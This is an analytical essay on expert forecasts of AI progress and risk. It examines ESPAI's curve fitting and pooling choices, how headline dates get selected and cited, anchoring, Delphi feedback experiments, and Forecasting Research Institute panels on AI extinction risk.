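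The ESPAI team used gamma curves, which have two adjustable settings, so a curve can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. The invented forecaster from earlier reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 15 and 90% after 40. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after about 34 years, about six years earlier than she said.

For each respondent, the team picked the gamma curve with the smallest squared error in probability. This method penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% it is a far bigger change of belief. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve could not fit all three points, it tended to fit two of them well and largely miss the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance of it taking longer at about 1 in 5,000 instead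 of 1 in 10. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

He tried a different error measure, several other standard families of curves, and a "flexible" type of his own that passes through all three points. The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary to a paid service, but he has published the fitted curves. None of these changes affected the pooled result much. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the individual gamma fits were acceptable. It probably helps that the headline date is a 50% date and the poor fits were always furthest off at the 10% or 90% point.

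### Pooling the curves

The choice of pooling rule matters much more. An analyst can choose a year and combine the probabilities respondents give for it, or choose a probability and combine the years in which their forecasts reach it. ESPAI takes the mean of the probabilities. A mean of the years would be useless, because each "never" is recorded as an enormous number that would outweigh all the other answers.

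Another way to combine forecasts is the *geometric mean of odds*. It converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasters, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, the square root of that is about 1/29.8, and the pooled probability is about 3.2%.

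Adamczewski compares this with the mean for two pairs of forecasts, shown in the first two rows below. The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so the last two rows add an invented third forecaster who answers 60%.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10% and 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
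| 0.1%, 10% and 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

When the lowest forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes, although that forecaster now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls by half or more. The median of three or more forecasts stays the same, and it also doesn't depend on how high the 60% forecast is.

Whether the pooled figure should react to an answer of 0.1% depends on whether the respondent meant it. The public's extinction estimates vary widely between answer formats, which is a reason for doubt. In ESPAI this question matters little, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled figure would be 0% even if 99 other people all said 50%.

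The usual fix is to cap extreme answers, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the choice of cap largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the ordinary mean when he caps answers at around 10% and 90%. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a little like treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, which is strange in a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

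He chose the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. He suspected that this is always true but had no proof. It is easy to show for an odd number of respondents. The median probability for 2050 is at least 20% exactly when more than half of the respondents give a probability of at least 20% for that year. Those are the people whose 20% date is 2050 or earlier, so the median 20% date is also 2050 or earlier.

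That property is convenient, but it doesn't affect accuracy, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He has high confidence in his flexible curves, but they make almost no difference to the results.

The mean and the median differ most where opinion is split. For full automation of labor, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones, which raised the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a pooled figure of 50% for either year, whether a mean or a median, would be close to almost no one's answer.

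### What each choice does to the date

Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median and merges the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations. These are its dates beside those from the published method:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

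(The table has 2110 as the 50% date for occupations, while the original paper has 2116, a figure he also quotes.)

In the middle column, 2073 is later than 2047 mainly because the merger gives half the weight to people who were thinking about occupations. His methods barely change the 50% date for each question on its own.

Merging the questions cannot by itself explain the last column, because his combined date of 2103 is earlier than both dates above it. If he had merged the questions but kept the mean, the combined curve would run halfway between the two published curves. It would be at 65% in 2110, halfway between 80% and 50%, and would reach 80% later. Using the median gives an earlier date because the median ignores how far the doubters' answers are from everyone else's.

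For earlier dates, the median lowers the probability instead. It gives a one in five chance by 2048, while the halfway curve would give about one in three. Taking the median therefore makes the panel look more skeptical about the next few decades and more confident about the end of the century.

A forum post introduced the December 2024 reanalysis under the title *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* If people had been told the dates from the HLMI curve, this is true of the 20% and 50% dates, but the 80% date moved seven years earlier.

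### Which date people quote

Adamczewski merges the two questions mainly because readers otherwise forget one of them. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

If the six writers who gave a single date had each chosen it by coin toss, all six would have picked the HLMI date about one time in 64. The count is small and informal, but the preference is probably not pure chance. The writers may have had an honest reason for it, since more than twice as many respondents answered the HLMI question. Still, someone who read about the survey only in these articles would probably never learn that a similar question produced a date 69 years later.

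The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues does better because it quotes both dates, but it discusses the gap between them only in a footnote. That footnote also gives the effect of framing within one definition as ten to 15 years, a little less than the 17 years between the two answer formats for HLMI.

The choice of summary statistic also affected the reported extinction risk. The 5% in the headlines that Scientific American described is a median, whereas the 2047 date comes from a mean. The mean answer to the plain question about AI advances was 16.2%, so summarizing extinction risk the way the survey team summarized timelines would have produced a headline figure about three times as high.

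### The case against merging

The merged date of 2073 prevents people from choosing between 2047 and 2116, but if respondents took "every task" and "all occupations" to describe different achievements, it is a forecast of neither. If everyone asked about tasks had answered 2047 and everyone asked about occupations had answered 2116, the median with equal weights would fall halfway between them, around 2081, a date no respondent gave.

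The headline date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted for half. If he had pooled the respondents without resampling, the HLMI group would have made up 69% of the total and the date would have been earlier. Equal weighting seems natural if the questions are two wordings of one question and neither wording is better. If one wording is better, it should count for more than half, but nobody knows which is better.

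He replies that anyone who objects to merging on principle should also object to the original team's decision to merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. He adds that scientists constantly aggregate things that are alike in some ways and different in others.

A person can consistently accept the first merger and reject the second. The two answer formats measure the same curve however anyone reads the question, whereas the questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event only on one reading.

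Merging also makes it harder to see how widely experts disagree, which is the result Adamczewski most wants people to notice. He concedes that part of the spread comes from framing. When half the answers concern tasks and half concern occupations, a wide range could mean that researchers hold very different views, or that they hold similar views but got different questions. "2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations" is hardly longer than a single date, and it lets readers see that the wording matters. The merged date seems worse in every respect except neatness, although he is right that some writers would drop the occupations date.

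Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. That favors the earlier HLMI date over 2073, but it would favor any method that produced earlier dates, so it can't show that the mean is a better pooling rule.

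### Giving a range

Adamczewski recommends, with very high confidence, showing how far apart the respondents are. The middle half of the merged answers gave automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. Earlier charts of the survey showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow 95% band around the average. That band measures how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, but a casual reader could easily mistake the narrow band for the range of expert opinion.

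He also advises against reducing the survey to the year when the forecast probability reaches 50%. Where space is short, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. For an even shorter summary, he suggests saying that they think it will most likely become feasible between those years.

This is good advice, but a range also depends on the analyst's choices, as a single date does. His range spans 55 years. At the same two probabilities, the published HLMI curve gives 2031 to 2110, or 79 years, and the FAOL curve gives a range of nearly 800 years. He notes that the median always produces a more concentrated curve than the mean, so his range looks more certain partly because he used the median. The shortest version also omits the 40% chance that the date falls outside the range.

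AI Impacts plans to use his code for future editions. The code can apply either pooling rule, and it replaces notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, so other people can now check the results. If the team also adopts his settings, it will need to recalculate the earlier editions with them. Otherwise the change in settings alone would move the headline date from 2047 to 2073, and it would look as if researchers had come to expect slower progress in AI.

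### Headlines about what researchers want

Surveys that ask for opinions instead of dates leave just as much room for selection. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

"Slowing or stopping" combines two different positions. A survey in which 50% want to slow down and 5% want to stop would report the same 55% as one in which 15% want to slow down and 40% want to stop. Both positions are also views about policy, and a researcher might want a slower pace because of jobs or energy use while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. The finding therefore doesn't by itself support a headline about catastrophic risk.

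The article's summary adds that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Showing that this has changed requires an earlier survey that asked similar people the same question. ESPAI has asked researchers about their preferred rate of progress, so repeating its exact wording would be one way to check. Readers would also need to see the answer options, the invitation and the response rate before taking "more than half" as the view of the field.

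An earlier University College London survey asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used the results to answer "Our survey suggests not". That headline goes beyond the question, which identifies only each person's greatest worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation, which is already happening. If every ESPAI respondent had reasoned this way, both surveys could be accurate, but one would have produced a headline about a 5% chance of extinction and the other a headline about unconcerned researchers.

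Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers in the London survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. The article described the group as optimistic or neutral on the whole, which fits 87% of them. It could have said just as correctly that 42% thought the risks were at least as great as the benefits.

### Published results as anchors for the next survey

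ESPAI respondents publish at AI conferences and are among the people most likely to read articles that quote the survey. The invitation also links to earlier editions. A respondent who has just seen "2047" may start from that year when estimating a date, so one edition's headline could anchor answers to the next.

Nobody appears to have tested whether published dates anchor later answers, and the dates from past editions are only weak evidence. The HLMI date was much steadier than the FAOL date between 2016 and 2022, as one would expect if respondents had anchored on the better-known HLMI date. But the FAOL date would vary more anyway because its sample was smaller. The HLMI date then moved 13 years in a single year, so if the published 2060 date was an anchor, it was too weak to stop respondents from changing their forecasts in response to the news.

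A split sample would be an easy way to measure the effect. Before asking everyone the HLMI question, the team could show a random third of respondents the sentence "In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task", show another third the equivalent sentence about occupations and 2116, and show the rest nothing.

Comparing the group that saw 2047 with the group that saw 2116 is a better test of steering than comparing either with the third group. A difference from the third group would not be enough to establish steering, because the views of thousands of colleagues are evidence, and a sensible person might move toward them. The two dates come from the same survey, but only 2047 answers the question that respondents are about to get, so some difference between the first two groups would still be reasonable. A cleaner test would show both groups a date for HLMI.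 One group would see 2040, from the fixed-probabilities respondents, and the other would see 2057, from the fixed-years respondents. The choice between those dates gives respondents no information about AI, so any gap between the groups would come from the choice of headline.

The answer would matter beyond ESPAI. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates, and they argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. If survey respondents and market traders have read each other's forecasts, the methods are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

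## What experiments show about the feedback Delphi coordinators write

Delphi panelists always see a summary of the group's earlier answers before they revise their own, whereas a researcher answering the next ESPAI may never have seen the last headline date. If panelists then move toward the summary, it is hard to tell whether they learned something from their colleagues or just followed a number. Several researchers have tried to find out by sending panelists made-up results.

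### False summaries

In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005), people with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes and saw invented group statistics between rounds. Most moved toward the invented figures, although they knew enough mathematics to reach a reasonable answer alone. This effect grew stronger over the rounds, and their confidence mostly rose too. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist.

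Moving toward a group's median is a sensible habit when the median is real, and Tolon's panelists had no reason to think that theirs was invented. As Dalkey pointed out, the median is always at least as close to the true value as half of the group's answers are. If the true value is above the median, for example, every answer below the median is further from the true value than the median is. The rise in the panelists' confidence is more worrying, because the invented figures contained no information about the shapes. A coordinator who takes growing confidence as a sign that the panel is getting closer to the truth could be badly wrong.

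*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) lists three earlier experiments that used fictitious first-round results, by Cyphert and Gant, by Francis, and by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer. In each, the average second-round answer moved toward the false feedback. Cyphert and Gant were collecting opinions about teacher education, and Francis was studying how majority views and expert confidence affect consensus. OBrien gives no figures for how far the answers moved, but he concluded that a coordinator could use Delphi to guide opinion as well as to collect it.

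Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer asked a class of 21 transportation planning students to rate the importance of nine goals for a new transportation link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they altered the results for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, so that the class seemed to care much less about it than it did. In the second round, the ratings for that goal changed more than the ratings for any other, by the equivalent of eight of the 21 students picking a different score. The researchers also recorded what happened once they stopped the deception.

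The students then saw the true second-round results, and by the third round their ratings looked much as they had at the start. The recovery was less complete than it looked, because the ratings changed by the equivalent of only three students between the second and third rounds, which cannot undo a change of eight. The researchers described a slight but lasting shift toward the false result. The average fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, but this is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the averages for two goals with honest feedback changed by 0.29 and 0.90 over the same rounds.

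A 1977 experiment with US Air Force officers had a better control. Two groups of 30 officers responded to the same 30 factual statements in a Delphi study. One group received false statistics on 15 statements and the other on the remaining 15, so for each statement, one group saw the real figures. The false statistics were highly successful in moving answers to the value the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. A similar study found the same for statements about values. However, the officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, the opposite of what happened in Tolon's study. A coordinator therefore cannot rely on confidence ratings to detect faulty feedback.

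These results don't show that the panelists changed their minds. O'Brien cites two studies in which convergence weakened as the time between rounds increased. The transportation students completed their first three rounds of ratings in a single two-hour class. Those who conformed most to the majority tended to report getting less out of the feedback. Anonymous panelists don't have to defend a change in their answers, and Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer suspected that anonymity had let some of the students conform in their ratings while keeping their original views.

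### Statistics, facts and reasons

Most coordinators don't want to deceive anyone, so their more practical problem is what to put in an honest summary. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) used 20 general-knowledge questions to test two changes to the usual feedback, which is the median and quartiles. Reporting individual percentiles, which show where each answer falls in the group's distribution, produced no more accurate answers than the usual feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and people changed more of their answers.

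This makes sense, because percentiles describe the same opinions in more detail, while panelists may learn something new from a fact. But researchers who ask general-knowledge questions know the answers, so they can tell which facts point toward them. A coordinator choosing facts about AI can't do that. One coordinator might tell a panel how quickly AI's benchmark scores have risen, and another might report how few companies have replaced staff with AI. Both facts would be true and relevant, but they would probably push the forecasts in opposite directions.

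The evidence on whether sharing reasons helps is more mixed. Dalkey's early trials showed no sign that it did. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (1996) compared second rounds in which people saw statistics, reasons without any averages, or no feedback at all. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate, while the other groups' changes did not.

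The group that saw no feedback is an important control because people revise their answers when asked the same question twice. Without such a group, researchers may credit the feedback with changes that would have happened anyway.

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, got a less encouraging result with forecasts of Australian rules football. They compared numerical feedback alone with numerical feedback plus the panelists' reasons. Panelists were more likely to change their forecasts if they were in a minority or had little confidence. Adding reasons had little effect on the final forecasts, even though panelists who gave better reasons also tended to forecast more accurately, so the panel mostly didn't use information that could have improved its forecasts. The reasons did pull panelists toward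 the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

The results may differ because Rowe and Wright's panelists saw reasons instead of numbers, while the football forecasters saw both. Someone who can see where the majority stands may read the reasons mainly as confirmation. A list of everyone's reasons also reveals the majority, because a view held by eight of ten panelists will usually come with more arguments than a view held by two.

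This explanation doesn't fit every result. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites an experiment by Best (1974) in which a Delphi group given both statistics and reasons was more accurate than a group given only statistics. It also cites Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), who found that statistics and reasons each improved accuracy compared with no feedback, and Lorenz and colleagues (2011), who found that statistical feedback over five rounds did not improve accuracy. Reasons probably help in some circumstances, but it is unclear which ones.

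Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran one of the few comparisons with real experts in a real Delphi study. Some experts received summary statistics and reasons, and the others received only reasons. The two groups changed their opinions to about the same degree. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement developed differently in the two groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. Those experts may have discovered disagreements that an average would have hidden. The study cannot show which group's opinions were better, because the items they rated had no known correct answer.

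More experts also dropped out of the group that received statistics. Dropouts can increase agreement without anyone changing an answer. If five panelists give probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%, and the last one leaves after seeing how far she is from the rest, the range shrinks from 55 percentage points to five. It is not known whether the experts who left held unusual views, but this could be a serious problem for Delphi studies in general. OBrien mentions a study that lost about 80% of its panel. Coordinators can easily check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left.

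### How feedback can improve accuracy

Delphi's defenders argue, reasonably, that feedback should help because people who are guessing have more reason to change their answers than people who know something about the question. If less accurate members change their answers more than accurate ones, the group's answer should improve.

In RAND's experiments with students, Dalkey found that, more often than not, anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How much students typically revised their answers depended on how far their first answer was from the group's median and how far it was from the truth. The students could not see how far they were from the truth, so something else they knew must have influenced their revisions.

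Gürçay and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. In a group of n people, let c be the number of others whom a person expects to beat on a question. If e₁ is the person's first estimate and M is the median of the group's first estimates, the second estimate is

e₂ = (c/n) × e₁ + (1 − c/n) × M.

Confident people stay near their first answers, while unconfident people move most of the way to the median. Suppose five panelists forecast how many data centers a region will have in five years, and the number turns out to be 100. Their first answers are 20, 40, 60, 90 and 110. The two with the highest answers each expect to be more accurate than all four others, the middle one expects to be more accurate than two, and the two lowest each expect to be more accurate than one. The formula gives second answers of 52, 56, 60, 84 and 100. The average error falls from 40 to about 30, and the group's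 mean moves closer to the truth, from 64 to about 70.

The median, however, is still 60. In a panel with an odd number of members, it cannot change, because nobody who moves toward the median goes past it and the person in the middle has no reason to move. (With an even number, the median lies between two people and can shift slightly if one of them moves more than the other.) An honest report of the median can make individual members more accurate and bring them into agreement, but on its own it does not improve the median, which is the figure a Delphi study usually publishes.

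The median improves only if at least one of the three lowest panelists moves above 60, which takes further information or a second look at the problem. Suppose the coordinator adds that the region already has 75 data centers open or nearly finished. The three lowest forecasts now look much too low, so those panelists change them to 80, 80 and 85. The other two had assumed something like this and keep their answers. The less accurate panelists have moved more, and this time the median rises from 60 to 85.

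Suppose the coordinator leaves out the fact and reports a false median of 30. If everyone moves two-thirds of the way toward that figure, the median falls to 40. The table below also shows the result if they move the same fraction toward the true median.

| | Answers | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 40, 60, 90, 110 | 60 | 90 |
| After the true median of 60 | 47, 53, 60, 70, 77 | 60 | 30 |
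| After a relevant fact | 80, 80, 85, 90, 110 | 85 | 30 |
| After a false median of 30 | 27, 33, 40, 50, 57 | 40 | 30 |

All three kinds of feedback reduce the range from 90 to 30, but one leaves the median 15 away from the truth and another leaves it 60 away. Measuring only agreement would miss this difference in accuracy.

A coordinator can also move the median without reporting anything false or telling the experts anything new about AI. ESPAI's answers on extinction from AI advances had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Suppose those answers were the first round of a Delphi study, and in each later round everyone moved a third of the way toward whichever figure the coordinator reported. The median would stay at 5% if the coordinator reported the median, but reporting the mean would raise it to about 8.7% in the second round and 11.2% in the third.

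Real panelists don't follow such simple rules. The RAND students usually saw only the median and quartiles, yet they often improved their group's answer. The most likely reason is that the feedback made some of them think again and remember things that moved their estimates past the median. Feedback can only help in this way if someone on the panel knows something useful.

Gürçay and colleagues' experiment shows why it matters which kind of accuracy a study measures. They asked students 16 questions, such as what share of US deaths heart disease causes, and had them answer each one twice. Each of the three conditions had between 92 and 96 participants. In one, students worked alone. In the other two, they met online in groups of eight to ten, saw one another's estimates and confidence, and had 90 seconds to exchange messages before answering again. Second answers were significantly more accurate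 on 12 of the 16 questions in both group conditions, and on none when students worked alone.

These scores measure how close individuals came to the truth, so they could improve a good deal even if the groups' medians hardly moved. People with bad answers gain by moving toward the middle. Agreement was also easier to produce than accuracy. In one group condition the spread of the estimates shrank on 14 questions, so on at least two of them the students came closer together without becoming significantly more accurate. The students could also write freely to one another, with no coordinator editing their messages, so the results are better evidence that sharing information helps than that Delphi summaries do.

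### The coordinator's control over reasons

Coordinators can calculate a median with a formula that anyone can check, but summarizing 30 paragraphs of argument as feedback requires many small decisions that panelists can't see.

Coordinators start shaping the feedback before anyone writes a comment, when they decide whom to ask for reasons. They often ask only the people with atypical answers. This gives minority arguments a hearing, but it also creates extra work for dissenters, who can avoid it by moving toward the middle. Many would move even if they weren't asked for reasons. In a Delphi exercise where nobody was asked for them, with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, more than half of the answers outside the group's middle range changed in the second round, compared with fewer than a third of those inside it. A coordinator who does ask for reasons therefore can't tell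 whether a panelist moved because of the arguments, the numbers or a wish to avoid writing an explanation.

After panelists submit their reasons, the coordinator chooses which to pass on. If 12 panelists argue for a late HLMI date and three argue for an early one, leaving out all three early arguments would be unfair. Leaving out just one because it is badly written could have a similar effect if it contained the best point.

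Merging similar arguments is harder to judge. If the 12 panelists all say that robots are improving slowly, and each of the three gives a different reason for expecting faster progress, a summary with one line per argument will have one line for the majority and three for the minority. The coordinator could add how many people made each argument, but the summary would then also report the majority view, which was the strongest influence on the football forecasters. Either choice is defensible, and they could easily produce different forecasts.

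Summaries with the same content can still differ in order and tone. Panelists reading a long document may pay more attention to the first argument than to the ninth. A coordinator might not notice the difference between "several panelists believe that progress is accelerating" and "several panelists point out that progress is accelerating", but only the second suggests that progress really is accelerating.

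Few experiments have directly tested how a coordinator's choices in writing feedback affect experts' answers. Experiments with false statistics show that invented numbers change people's answers. Comparisons of feedback types show what happens when reasons are present or absent, which is only a crude test of selection, and Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested the effect of adding a fact. Nobody appears to have held a panel's reasons constant and varied their order, how the coordinator merged them, or the tone of the summary. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists the style of facilitation among the factors that might affect whether people change their opinions for the better. The list came from reading and brainstorming, and the paper's experiment tested group size and the diversity of opinions instead. Group size affected how often people changed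 their answers but not how much the answers improved, another sign that opinion change is a poor measure of benefit.

Testing the coordinator's choices would not be difficult. After an ordinary first round, a team could randomly assign each panelist to receive one of two summaries of the same answers and reasons, differing only in the order of the arguments. The team could use the same method to test how the coordinator merges arguments and the tone of the summary. It should compare the two groups after a single round of feedback, because in later rounds each group would be responding to its own members' answers, and a small initial difference could grow.

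In another version of the experiment, two people would independently summarize the same reasons, each trying to be fair. If panelists' forecasts depended on which summary they read, the final consensus would partly reflect who the coordinator was. This would measure ordinary steering better than the experiments with false statistics, because most steering by coordinators is presumably unintentional.

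### From almanac questions to AI forecasts

Most of these participants were students or people doing unfamiliar tasks for a researcher. AI experts have spent years thinking about their field, and some have published forecasts they might be embarrassed to abandon. They may well change their estimates less in response to feedback than a student guessing the height of a building.

O'Brien's review gives some reason not to overstate the difference. In one study, 26 experts and 25 housewives gave forecasts of home communications services that hardly differed. In another, 58 senior scientists and science administrators predicted how technology would change American values. A later researcher put the same questions to 192 engineering students and then to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. However, these studies compared the groups' answers, not how strongly each group responded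 to feedback, so experts and students who started with the same forecast could still differ in how readily they changed it.

Whether feedback helps probably depends more on the type of question than on the type of person. Feedback improves accuracy when the people who hold firm are the ones who are right. This is plausible for almanac questions, because someone who half remembers the population of London has a good reason to stick to her answer. But Gürçay and colleagues note that even for these questions, some studies have found only a weak connection between confidence and accuracy. Nobody knows yet when HLMI will arrive, and the firmest panelists may be those most committed to a particular theory of AI progress. If so, the less committed panelists would move toward them, and there would be no reason to expect a better forecast.

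False feedback can steer a panel whether or not anyone on it knows the answer. It moved the students' ratings of transportation goals and the officers' responses to statements about values, where there was no correct answer. It also moved the estimates of Tolon's panelists, who could have calculated a reasonable figure themselves. An AI researcher asked for a date several decades away has much less to check the group's figure against. The harmful effect of feedback is therefore more likely than the helpful one to carry over to AI panels, though the size of either is unknown.

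The football study is the closest of these experiments to real forecasting because its panelists were predicting events that had not happened yet. It found that they were swayed by the majority rather than by good arguments. Unlike people forecasting the automation of all human work, though, football forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so they have a chance to find out whose reasoning to trust.

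Some questions about AI resolve quickly, such as what the best score on a particular benchmark will be in six months. A panel of AI experts could forecast several dozen of these, with members randomly assigned to see statistics, reasons, both or neither before forecasting again. Comparing the groups' errors as well as their agreement would show whether feedback makes experts' forecasts more accurate or only moves them closer together. Better short-term forecasts would not prove that feedback helps with forecasts for 2050, but if reasons failed to improve short-term forecasts, it would be hard to argue that they improve long-term ones.

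## Feedback in real panels on AI, and summaries written by AI

Four recent panels questioned people about AI in stages, with reading material in between. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of them, in which participants wrote most of the arguments themselves. The other two were Delphi studies, in which coordinators prepared the feedback. Some coordinators now use large language models for part of this work.

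### Experts and superforecasters arguing directly

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters made individual forecasts, then refined their numbers and reasons in teams over four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts, and also reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either experts or superforecasters. The final median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

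The organizers wrote one text that could have steered the answers, a set of background notes. For AI risk, the notes listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others had taken the highest estimate, 1 in 10, as the most extreme respectable view and didn't want to go above it. The list may well have pulled answers toward 5%, but both groups had access to it, so it could explain the eightfold gap between them only if superforecasters were much better at ignoring it.

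A more mundane reason for the lack of movement is that some participants hardly argued. One recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and a superforecaster complained that the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. If participants never read the other side's best arguments, we can't learn much from their forecasts about how experts respond to those arguments.

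### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project mostly rules out that explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 skeptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

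| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

How much the groups converged depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, it shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9, nearly all because the concerned group lowered its estimate. In relative terms, each group moved by a fifth, the skeptics up and the concerned down, but the concerned estimate was still 167 times the skeptical one, down from 250 times. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments, so even this modest convergence may have had other causes.

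The institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but a commenter under its announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out a point. The concerned group's own summary had listed that point first: avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This is only one omission, but the skeptics were careful people who had spent weeks on the subject, and a coordinator summarizing dozens of strangers could easily do worse.

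Changing the question narrowed the gap between the groups far more than the debate did. When the institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including major declines in population and very low well-being, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The questions differ, so the answers aren't inconsistent, but a writer could choose either pair of medians for a headline about how far experts disagree.

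### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

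There is a limit to what any such question can do, so the small result from eight weeks' work is less disappointing than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

Take an invented pair. The concerned forecaster gives the METR finding a 60% chance. She would put the risk at 26% if it happened and 11% if it didn't, so today she says

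0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 11 = 20%.

The skeptic gives the finding a 40% chance and would forecast 0.24% if METR made it and 0.04% if it didn't. Weighted by those chances, the skeptic's forecast today is 0.12%. The gap between the two forecasters is now 19.88 percentage points. It would grow to 25.76 points if METR made the finding and shrink to 10.96 if it didn't. If the true chance of the finding is 50%, halfway between their estimates, the average gap afterwards would be 18.36 points, about 8% smaller than today's.

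If the two had agreed on the chance of the finding, and that chance was right, the average gap would not have changed. A crux is expected to narrow a disagreement only to the extent that people disagree about the crux itself. The two groups agreed about some of the most obvious candidates. For example, the skeptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

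### Resistance to steering or failure to learn

Neither project tried to steer its participants with a false median or a slanted summary, so we can't conclude that people who kept their views through 80 hours of argument would also ignore a number on a page. People can examine an argument and reject it, but the ends of a response scale may influence them without their noticing. A change of format and examples, without any argument, lowered the public's estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

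One result suggests that feedback about peers could sway both groups. The institute found that a highly informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk over time, and a Delphi summary reports such changes. A skeptic who has heard every argument might still reconsider if a coordinator told her, truthfully or not, that half of the other skeptics had doubled their estimates.

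Some participants presumably failed to learn, because the two groups' estimates can't both be well calibrated, but it is harder to say who should have moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's near-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on those questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, and that the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Most people would therefore have done better on short-term questions by moving toward the median, but it is unknown whether that holds for extinction.

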